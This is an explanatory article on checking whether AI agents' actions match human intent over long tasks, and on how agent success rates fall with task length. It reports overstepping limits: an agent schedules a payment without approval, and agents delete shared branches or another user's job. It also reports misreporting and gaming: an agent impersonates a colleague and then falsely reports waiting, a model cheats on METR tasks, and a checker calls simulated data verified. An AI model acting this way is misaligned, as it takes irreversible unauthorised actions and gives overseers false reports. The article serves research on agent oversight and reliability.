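# Verifying that an AI agent's actions still match human intent over long multi-step tasks

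## What it means for an agent's actions to match intent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out with software tools and reading the result. People already use agents in software engineering, healthcare and customer service, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies. A single task can take dozens or hundreds of actions, and the person who assigned it may see little beyond the agent's final report. Verifying an agent means checking, during or after the task, whether its actions still match what that person wanted and allowed. Longer tasks are harder to verify because each action is another chance to go wrong and later actions build on earlier ones.

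### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model puts the user's request into a prompt, the text the model receives as input. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model responds with a message. One round of reasoning, action and observed result is a step. The full sequence of steps in one attempt at a task is a run, which research papers often call a trajectory.

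Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, illustrate a run with a cooking assistant. The user asks for a healthy dinner recipe and an order for the ingredients. The agent searches a recipe database, asks the user to pick a dish, fetches the ingredient list, checks it against the pantry and orders whatever is missing. In their notation the agent draws its action at step t from a model f:

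aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here p is the user's prompt, Trₜ₋₁ is the run so far, and Mₜ is any memory the agent keeps between tasks. The "~" means the action is chosen partly at random, so the same situation can produce different actions on different attempts.

The model chooses each new action using the record of the run so far, so a wrong price picked up at one step is still in the model's input at the next, unless the program has shortened the record to save space. The final message is only a fraction of what the agent produces. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine. Someone who reads only the final message sees the agent's description of the work.

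### A twenty-step example

In a hypothetical task, an office manager asks an agent to match last month's supplier invoices to the company's purchase orders, prepare payments for those that match and ask about the rest. The agent must not make any payment until the manager approves it. The agent also has the office's standing procedure, which ends with updating the ledger and sending a note to each supplier.

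| Step | What the agent does | Effect beyond its own working files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the accounts mailbox for invoices | None |
| 2 | Downloads them | None |
| 3 | Copies order numbers, quantities and prices into a worksheet | None |
| 4 | Checks the list of regular suppliers for missing invoices | None |
| 5 | Opens the purchase orders | None |
| 6 | Opens the price list (**fault: the list is out of date**) | None |
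| 7 | Pairs each invoice with an order | None |
| 8 | Compares quantities | None |
| 9 | Compares prices | None |
| 10 | Sorts the invoices into matches and mismatches | None |
| 11 | Gathers the documents behind each mismatch | None |
| 12 | Sends the manager questions about the mismatches | A message reaches the manager |
| 13 | Records the manager's answers | None |
| 14 | Creates a draft payment for each match | Drafts appear in the payment system |
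| 15 | Fills in bank details and due dates | The drafts change |
| 16 | Checks the drafts against the invoices | None |
| 17 | Submits the drafts for approval (**fault: it schedules one payment**) | The bank will send money on the due date |
| 18 | Updates the ledger | A record that colleagues rely on changes |
| 19 | Writes to the suppliers | Emails leave the company |
| 20 | Reports to the manager | A message reaches the manager |

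At step 6, the agent opens last year's price list instead of the current one, which is in the same shared folder. A stationery supplier has since cut the price of a paper order from $1,200 to $1,000 but has billed the old price. Because the invoice matches the old list, the agent doesn't include the discrepancy in its questions for the manager, and at step 14 it drafts a payment that is $200 too high.

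At step 17, the agent schedules a bank payment for the cleaning company's bill, which is due the next day, to avoid a late fee. The amount is correct, and the fault at this step has nothing to do with prices.

Most of the twenty steps affect nothing outside the agent's own worksheet. The manager can delete a draft payment, and a bookkeeper can correct the ledger, although a colleague may already have acted on the wrong entry. An email to a supplier can't be unsent, and a scheduled payment goes out on its date unless somebody cancels it first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, calls for extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

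The number of steps in a run is a poor measure of what is at stake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was, copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes. The two actions that mattered were renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, which were the only ones that changed anything outside the agent.

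### Instruction, intent and authority

The instruction is what the manager told the agent. The intent is what the manager wanted, including unstated conditions such as using current prices. Authority is the set of actions the manager has permitted. It is narrower than what the agent is technically able to do, because the login that lets the agent draft a payment also lets it schedule one. Any action outside the agent's authority is overreach, even if it does no harm, so the payment to the cleaning company is overreach although it was correct and on time.

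Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things that an AI system might follow. One is the literal instruction. The standard warning against this is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. The system might also follow the expressed intention, which is what the person means by the words, or the revealed preference, which is what the person's behaviour suggests they favour. Gabriel also lists informed preferences, interests and moral values, which have less bearing on an office task.

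Gabriel advises caution about inferring people's preferences from their behaviour instead of asking them, because many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour and an observer learns little from behaviour about situations that rarely arise. If the manager has approved every cleaning bill for two years, the approvals fit a manager who simply wants the bill paid and, equally well, one who checks it every month and has so far found nothing wrong. The second kind of manager loses that check when the agent pays first. Gabriel also doubts that an AI system should always follow even a clearly expressed intention, since people can be misinformed or want something harmful.

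In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of alignment based on motive. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called it intent alignment, which an AI system has if it is trying to do what its user wants. By that standard, the agent at step 6 may be fully aligned, because it was trying to use the right prices but opened the wrong file. The definition helps separate bad aims from bad execution, but the stationery supplier still gained $200 from the mistake. Anyone checking the run needs to know both whether the actions were right and whether the agent meant well, and has only indirect evidence of the agent's intent.

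OpenAI classifies these failures differently. It counts misunderstanding as a misaligned goal, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Execution errors are mistakes by an assistant that understood the task. Under that scheme, the price list example would be an execution error, while an agent that took "prepare payments" to mean "make payments" would have a misaligned goal, even if it was trying to help.

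An agent can understand the user's goal and still lack permission for the means it chooses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases from the company's coding agent. When a user asked it to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base), the agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. When another user said "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been somebody else's. Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour, where the agent takes initiative beyond what the user would approve, from honest mistakes, where it misjudges what an action will affect. The company's test is whether the user authorised the action, and it is not enough that the action relates to the user's goal. Step 17 fails this test even though paying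 bills on time is an obvious goal of any accounts office.

The same action can match or violate intent depending on what happened before it. Siu and colleagues treat security as a relation between an action and its context, which includes who authorised the action and for what purpose. If the manager had approved the cleaning bill that morning, the agent would have had the authority to schedule the payment. Authority also depends on the source of a request. Under OpenAI's rules, text that arrives through a tool has no authority by default, so the words "pay immediately" on a supplier's invoice count as information, not as an order.

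### Three verdicts on one run

Wang and colleagues write a task specification as S = (G, I, A, B). For the invoice task the four parts might look like this:

- **G, the outcome:** every invoice from last month has either a draft payment or a question to the manager, the ledger is up to date and the suppliers have their notes.
- **I, the conditions that must hold throughout:** no money leaves the account without approval.
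- **A, the authorised actions:** reading the mailbox and the shared folder, drafting payments, editing the ledger, and writing to the manager and the suppliers.
- **B, the budget:** two hours and 200 tool calls.

A run is a sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ, xₙ, where x stands for the state of the agent and its surroundings, a for an action and o for an observed result. The agent completes the task if G is true of the final state xₙ. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action aₜ belongs to A and that the conditions in I hold wherever they apply. Wang and colleagues also allow for safe termination, in which the agent stops in a way the specification permits, by declining to continue or by handing the matter to a person. In the run with the renamed account, the agent did not achieve G, which required a copy of the code and a running server, and it changed the user directory,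 which A did not permit.

S includes intent only as far as somebody has written it into G, I or A. A run whose only fault is using the old price list fully meets the specification above, because every invoice has a draft payment or a question, and opening a file in the shared folder was an authorised action. Requiring every price to come from the current list would expose the fault, but somebody would have had to think of that condition beforehand. Finishing the task, staying within authority and serving the intent are therefore separate judgements, because an agent can fail at any one of them while succeeding at the other two.

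| What happens in the invoice run | Finishes the task as specified | Stays within authority | Serves the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses last year's price list and does everything else correctly | Yes | Yes | No |
| It corrects a misspelt supplier address in the company directory without permission to edit it | Yes | No | Yes |
| It finds two price lists, asks which is current and stops when no answer comes | No | Yes | Yes |
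| It schedules the cleaning company's payment before approval | Yes | No | No |

In the last row, the manager did want the cleaning company paid, but also wanted to see each payment first, and the agent paid without giving the manager a chance to decide.

Published scores often cover only one criterion, such as task completion or safety. Dantas and colleagues favour a combined measure, the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly while also satisfying a stated safety property. This rate cannot be calculated from separate completion and safety rates. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and breaks no safety rule in 90 of 100, its safe success rate may be anything from 70% to 80%, depending on how many of the unsafe runs were also unfinished. The measure checks safety only against the stated property, so it does not account for unstated wishes.

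### Why nobody can write the intent out in full

A longer specification can't fully solve the problem, because a user cannot list in advance every permission a task will need. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes this to the agent's vast range of possible actions, the new sub-goals that appear as it works, and changes in the systems around it. Many decisions also depend on what an action means in context. For example, whether an agent may safely delete all the temporary files in a project folder depends on how the owner uses that folder, so a list of forbidden commands cannot settle the question.

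Sometimes a person's intent is too incomplete to write down in full. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who sees intentions as parts of larger plans that people leave partial and fill in as needed. The manager may never have considered what should happen when a supplier bills an old price, and will form a view only when it happens.

Translating a person's intent into a formal specification can also change its meaning. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark in which language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the meaning. This is one benchmark in a narrow domain, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of their survey's principal findings as very low. The kind of failure matters more here than the percentage, because the translations were usually well formed, so a program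 could use one to check an agent's plan and approve a plan that meets the wrong requirement.

### Two routes to judging intent

During the task, a person or a system has to judge whatever the specification leaves open. Wang, Li and Tian describe two ways to do this. In the first, a model infers the intent by comparing each proposed action with the user's original request and deciding whether the request justifies the action. In the second, the person states the intent directly by writing rules, approving or rejecting individual actions, or limiting which folders and services the agent can reach.

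They argue that the person's own statements are the more basic of the two. A rule that allows the agent to read files in one project folder gives the same answer every time. A model that must decide whether some other file is relevant to the task has to guess at facts the user never supplied, and an attacker who can mislead the agent with planted text may be able to mislead the judging model too. They accept that models will improve, but hold that no improvement can recover information missing from the request. That seems right, though a better model may also be better at recognising that something is missing and asking for it. OpenAI, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, expects its models to fill in missing details on their own in agentic work while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

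Stating intent takes attention. A single coding task can produce dozens of approval requests, and people who face that many stop reading them. Having the agent infer intent is appealing because it requires no attention from the user.

In April 2026, agent systems mostly relied on people to state their intent. Of the 21 commercial and open-source systems that Wang, Li and Tian examined, 16 let users limit the agent's reach, 15 asked for approval during the run and 14 accepted written rules. They found none that based its checks on a model's interpretation of the user's request. The last finding is already out of date, because Anthropic's auto mode uses a model to read the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions and decide whether the user has authorised each of the riskier ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, it became the standard setting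 for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026, while Enterprise customers still had to switch it on. Users can still write rules about what to trust and what to block, and after three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent stops and a human decides.

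## How success rates fall as tasks get longer

The invoice run has two faults in twenty steps. A simple formula gives a first estimate of how quickly the risk of a mistake grows with the number of steps. If a task has N steps, all of them necessary, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, then

P(success) = pᴺ

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting 20 right | Chance of getting 100 right |
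|---|---|---|
| 99.74% | 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 97% | 54% | 5% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |

An agent that makes an average of one mistake per hundred steps would get nearly a fifth of 20-step invoice runs wrong. To complete 95% of runs without a mistake, it could make only one mistake in about 390 steps.

The formula assumes that every step is necessary, that errors are independent and that nothing repairs a mistake. None of these assumptions is quite true of the invoice task. Step 4, the search for missing invoices, makes no difference in a month when none are missing. Opening the wrong price list at step 6 invalidates the price comparison at step 9, so those two errors are not independent. At step 16 the agent checks the draft payments against the invoices, which would catch an amount it had mistyped at step 14. The check would not catch the $200 overcharge, because the invoice itself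 has the old price.

Success is more likely than pᴺ when some steps are unnecessary, when the agent repairs its errors, or when errors tend to fall in the same runs. For example, suppose an agent gets each step of a 20-step task wrong 5% of the time. If all its errors fall in the same 5% of runs, 95% of its runs are error-free, compared with 36% if errors are independent.

It is also hard to measure p, because a step has no standard size. Reading twelve invoices could be one step or twelve. The largest body of evidence therefore measures task length by how long the task takes a person.

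### Time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit, times people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. Its main measure, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), is the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that an agent completes half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours.

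METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the task set from 170 to 228. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times are skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who generally get the same instructions as the agent.

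In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that about four people typically attempt each task and that METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

METR then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

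ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time for the task and p is the agent's chance of success, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. The numbers α and β are specific to each agent. Every doubling of t reduces the logarithm of the odds by β. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p = 0.5, which is 2 to the power α/β. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p = 0.8.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on the original task set, according to figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. It would succeed about 36% of the time on a task of 4 hours 34 minutes, twice its 50% horizon.

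METR's time horizon measures a task by how long it takes a human, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work on its own. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take an agent far less than two hours. Tasks of the same human length can also need different numbers of steps. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) found that document tasks which take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25. Repeating a task does not make it longer. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

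The human times are for people new to the project, and someone who already knows the code or the company would often be faster. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a three-hour horizon on software tasks is weak evidence that an agent can complete the invoice task, even if that task takes a bookkeeper three hours. METR also scores only whether the agent finished the task as specified, not whether the result was what the person intended.

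### The newest measurements

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

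The first four rows are from METR's January 2026 update, whose larger task set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The last row is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the set has few very long tasks and the times people need for many of them are guesses. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

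Agents soon became too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR declined to give a firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

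METR's latest results appeared on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report uses new tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

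The update also tested models on work that requires judgment, and they did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with a clear, checkable answer, and may be far too long for other tasks.

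The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another. With an error of that size, a reported horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

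Equal proportional increases in the horizon can also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with task length up to 2 minutes, hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, and then rose steadily again. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

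### A constant hazard rate

METR's logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) hypothesizes that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next stretch of work given no failure so far, stays constant throughout a task. It would do so if the task were a chain of small subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. This is the same pᴺ formula, with length measured in minutes of human work instead of steps.

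If the hazard rate is h per minute, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−ht)

The 50% horizon is the length at which S(t) is one half, T₅₀ = ln 2 / h. Substituting for h gives

S(t) = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

T₅₀, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, behaves like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so S(2t) = S(t)². An agent with a 50% chance of getting one day's work right has a 25% chance of getting two days' work right. This is how Ord explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't be relied on to do two.

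The same equation gives the horizon for any other success rate q:

T_q = T₅₀ × ln q / ln 0.5

| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of T₅₀ | If T₅₀ is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 12.9 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 6.1 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 3.5 minutes |

On this model, an agent that has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a working week is 99% reliable only on tasks of about half an hour. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, agents will reach 99% reliability at a given task length about four years after they reach 50%. At the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the gap is a little under two years.

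Ord tested the idea against METR's early results by drawing exponential curves over the published charts. The curves fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, better for some models and worse for others. Ord preferred the exponential curves because they have one adjustable number instead of two. The theory predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about a quarter (15 minutes to 59 minutes), which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For GPT-5 it was less than a fifth (25 minutes to 137 minutes).

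A constant hazard rate fitted human performance less well. People succeeded on about half the tasks at 1.5 hours, which would predict a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Perhaps people are better at noticing and correcting their own earlier mistakes. Ord also suggests that the pattern could arise because the chart pools people of different abilities. The weaker ones fail early, so the stronger ones account for most of the successes on long tasks.

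### A hazard rate that falls

The Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model how machines wear out, drops the assumption that the hazard rate is constant. It gives

S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)^κ)

where λ sets the overall time scale and κ sets how the hazard rate changes. If κ = 1 the hazard rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If κ is above 1 the hazard rate rises, as it does for a worn car part. If κ is below 1 it falls, so that an agent which has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

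A January 2026 reanalysis of METR's data put κ between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and at about 0.37 for humans. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but their κ was no closer to the human figure. For three values of κ, and a 50% horizon of one hour in each case, the formula gives:

| κ | Success on a six-minute task | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard rate) | 93% | 6% |
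| 0.7 (within the range for leading models) | 87% | 16% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 74% | 31% |

An agent with a lower κ succeeds more often on long tasks but less often on short ones. The agent with κ = 0.7 is more than twice as likely as the agent with κ = 1 to finish the four-hour task, but it fails about twice as often on the six-minute task.

There is almost no evidence that the Weibull curve fits better than the logistic one. Each curve was the better fit for seven of the 14 models compared, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The two curves are nearly identical for success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the informative data are.

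A κ below 1 does not show that agents become more careful or recover from errors as they go. METR's success data record whether an agent passed each task, not when it went wrong, and the long and short tasks are different tasks. Ord notes that mixing easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. Overall, it succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate that matched the one-hour result would predict only 4% success on four-hour tasks. The pooled hazard rate falls with task length even though the rate for each kind of task is constant.

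### Benchmarks that vary the length

Two studies from 2026 deliberately varied task length. Khanal and colleagues built 396 tasks, divided equally among three kinds of work and four lengths, and ran ten open-weight models (models anyone can download) on each task three times. They did this with two versions of the program surrounding the model, for 23,392 runs in total. They also gave partial credit, from 0 to 1, for the subtasks an agent completed. The figures below are averages over the ten models, using the simpler program.

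| Human time | Tasks completed | Partial credit, software | Partial credit, web research | Partial credit, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

As tasks got longer, success rates fell steeply on software work but hardly changed on document work. This is consistent with long document tasks needing few tool calls. An office task such as matching invoices to orders is closer to the document tasks, but unlike the tasks tested, it also involves a payment system and other people.

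Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than pᴺ predicts, and attribute this to agents persisting in their early errors. Their calculation treats a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so it should have completed 0.758⁴ = 33% of long ones, but it completed 22%. Across all ten models, however, six did worse than the same calculation predicts on medium tasks, and eight did better on long ones. DeepSeek V3, for example, completed 85% of long tasks, compared with a predicted 74%. Some of these gaps are within the margin of error, but overall the results look more like an early drop followed by a levelling off.

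The other study, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), found nearly the opposite shape. It introduced a benchmark called HORIZON, which defines a task's length as the fewest actions that could complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent takes more actions than that. The researchers lengthened tasks by adding steps that an agent could not skip, such as extra permission checks, or by joining several tasks into one. Each set of longer tasks also kept all the shorter ones, to avoid comparing unrelated tasks.

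In one study, versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 completed more than 3,100 runs on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. Success rates held steady or declined gently as the tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. They collapsed on web tasks after very little lengthening and fell steeply from the start on robot tasks, but held up for longer on operating-system and database tasks. After the drop, different models did about equally badly in every domain except the robot tasks.

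A constant hazard rate can't produce a success rate that stays flat and then drops sharply, because an exponential curve loses the most percentage points at the beginning. Taken at face value, HORIZON's results imply a hazard rate that rises with task length, whereas the Weibull fits imply one that falls. But the two measure length differently. HORIZON measures it by the number of subtasks combined in a task, and each added subtask may add several actions and make the whole task harder to plan. METR measures it by the time a human takes, across mostly unrelated tasks. With any of these formulas, it is unreliable to extrapolate a success rate far beyond the length at which it was measured, or to another kind of work.

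### Why very high reliability is hard to measure

A company would want its payments agent to succeed much more than half the time, and the three curves differ widely on how long a task it could then handle. GPT-5's original 50% and 80% horizons were 137 and 25 minutes. A logistic curve through both points puts its 99% horizon at about 29 seconds, and a Weibull curve through them puts it at about 14 seconds. Ord's constant hazard rate, which can match only the 50% figure, puts it at about two minutes.

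A tester needs about 300 independent runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, and about 3,000 to show that it succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. Running one task 300 times would show only how reliable the agent is on that task.

METR gives this as one reason for not reporting a 99% horizon. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. Broken tasks also matter more at such a high success rate. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program, a perfect agent scores 99%, and a tester can't distinguish it from an agent that really fails one task in a hundred. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow in much the same way as those at 50% and 80%, but hasn't measured this.

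### A success rate is not one coin toss per task

A 50% success rate can combine tasks that an agent always completes, tasks that it always fails and tasks on which its results vary. METR found this pattern with GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, six runs of a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

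Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's whole set. They grouped repeated runs by model and task. If the runs were independent, a standard fit would predict that about 60% of the groups would all succeed or all fail, but 83% did. The pattern also appears in customer-service tasks. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, τ-bench, in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks but succeeded on all eight of eight attempts only 25% of the time. Eight independent attempts, each with a 61% chance of success, would all succeed about 2% of the time.

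Repeating a task is therefore a poor way to find out whether an agent can be trusted with a different task, or to fix a failure. A second run might well use the right price list if the invoice agent opened the old one by chance. But if it opened the old list because that file comes first in the folder, it will overpay the stationery supplier on every run until somebody moves the file.

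## What happens inside a run after the first mistake

A success rate shows how many runs failed, but not at which step each one went wrong or whether the agent could still have recovered. Finding that out requires reading the runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 were tasks in a computer terminal (which they call computer use), 565 were software repairs and 102 were biological data analysis. The software runs averaged 28 steps and the computer-use runs 33, both somewhat longer than the invoice run.

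### How mistakes cluster

Annotators marked a step as a mistake if it met three conditions. The agent had to commit to something, so reading a file did not count. The step had to be wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point. It also had to lead the task away from a solution, even if a later step could bring it back. The first mistake is the earliest such step. Two people looked for it independently in every run, and a third settled their disagreements. Agreement between the first two was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

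Every step in the software and computer-use runs has a label, so steps that followed a correct step can be compared with steps that followed a wrong one.

| Kind of work | Chance of a wrong step after a correct one | Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

If each step has a 3% chance of a fresh mistake, 46% of twenty-step runs contain at least one (1 − 0.97²⁰). At 5.3%, the figure is 66%. If the chance of a wrong step depends only on the step before it, about 4.8% of all software steps are wrong in the long run. Without clustering, mistakes at that rate would appear in 63% of twenty-step runs instead of 46%.

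Under the same assumption, a streak of wrong steps lasts only about 1.7 steps in software work and 2.4 in computer use, so agents soon return to steps that look right. But an agent can take correct steps from a wrong starting point, so Rahman and colleagues count an agent as recovered only if it goes on to solve the task.

### Noticing a mistake and recovering from it

By that standard, agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs that contained a first mistake. In 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake in their written reasoning, and in 72.6% they kept going without correcting it, for example by making new mistakes or declaring the task done. Agents that noticed the mistake had usually just received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught it in about one run in seven. People marked the mistakes, but language models judged whether the agent had noticed them.

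Recovery depended a lot on the kind of work. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test exposed the error and a passing test confirmed the fix. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but recovered only 19% of the time. Within each kind of work, noticing made almost no difference. For example, computer-use agents recovered in 18% of the runs where they noticed the mistake and 16% of those where they didn't. The invoice agent gets even less feedback than an agent in a terminal, since a payment system accepts a draft for either $1,000 or $1,200.

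In 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs (83.5% according to a chart in the same paper), the failure was silent, meaning that annotators had labelled the last step correct. In about half of these silent failures, they had found no wrong step at all. Across all three kinds of work, 588 failed runs, or about 43% of failures, had no identifiable first mistake. Rahman and colleagues think these failures built up gradually from several weak decisions. Looking for the first mistake therefore doesn't help with a large share of failed runs.

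The mistakes that are easiest to see in a log are often consequences of earlier ones. Faulty actions, such as rejected commands and pointless repetitions, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning mistakes made up 46% of first mistakes. The share of mistakes that did not follow from an earlier one fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

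A step can be labelled correct even if nobody authorised it. A language model searched all the runs for unsafe actions and flagged 65, none of them necessary for the task and three quarters of them irreversible. Annotators had labelled 54% of these steps correct, because the labels measure progress towards a solution. The invoice agent's early payment at step 17 could be labelled correct for the same reason. Two judging models gave different estimates of how common unsafe actions were, so the count of 65 is uncertain.

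### Early faults and unused evidence

Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner", also traced the origins of failure in 95 runs. In most of them, a team of agents was trying to answer a research question. A separate instance of Anthropic's model Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure. In the 88 runs where its position could be measured, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, or around step 4 of a twenty-step run. Typically, another 67% of the run passed before the wrong result appeared.

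In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven of the 68. They ignored it in 60 (88%), never mentioning it in 41 and acknowledging it but carrying on in 19. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically based their new plan on the same false belief as the old one, so the problem came back in another form.

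All 95 runs failed, so the study can't show how often agents use such evidence and succeed. No person checked the annotations, but 88 of the runs already had a human judgment of which step was decisive. Claude chose the same step or a neighbouring one in 59% of those runs. In 37 runs it chose an earlier step than the human, often because the wrong assumption was already in the plan.

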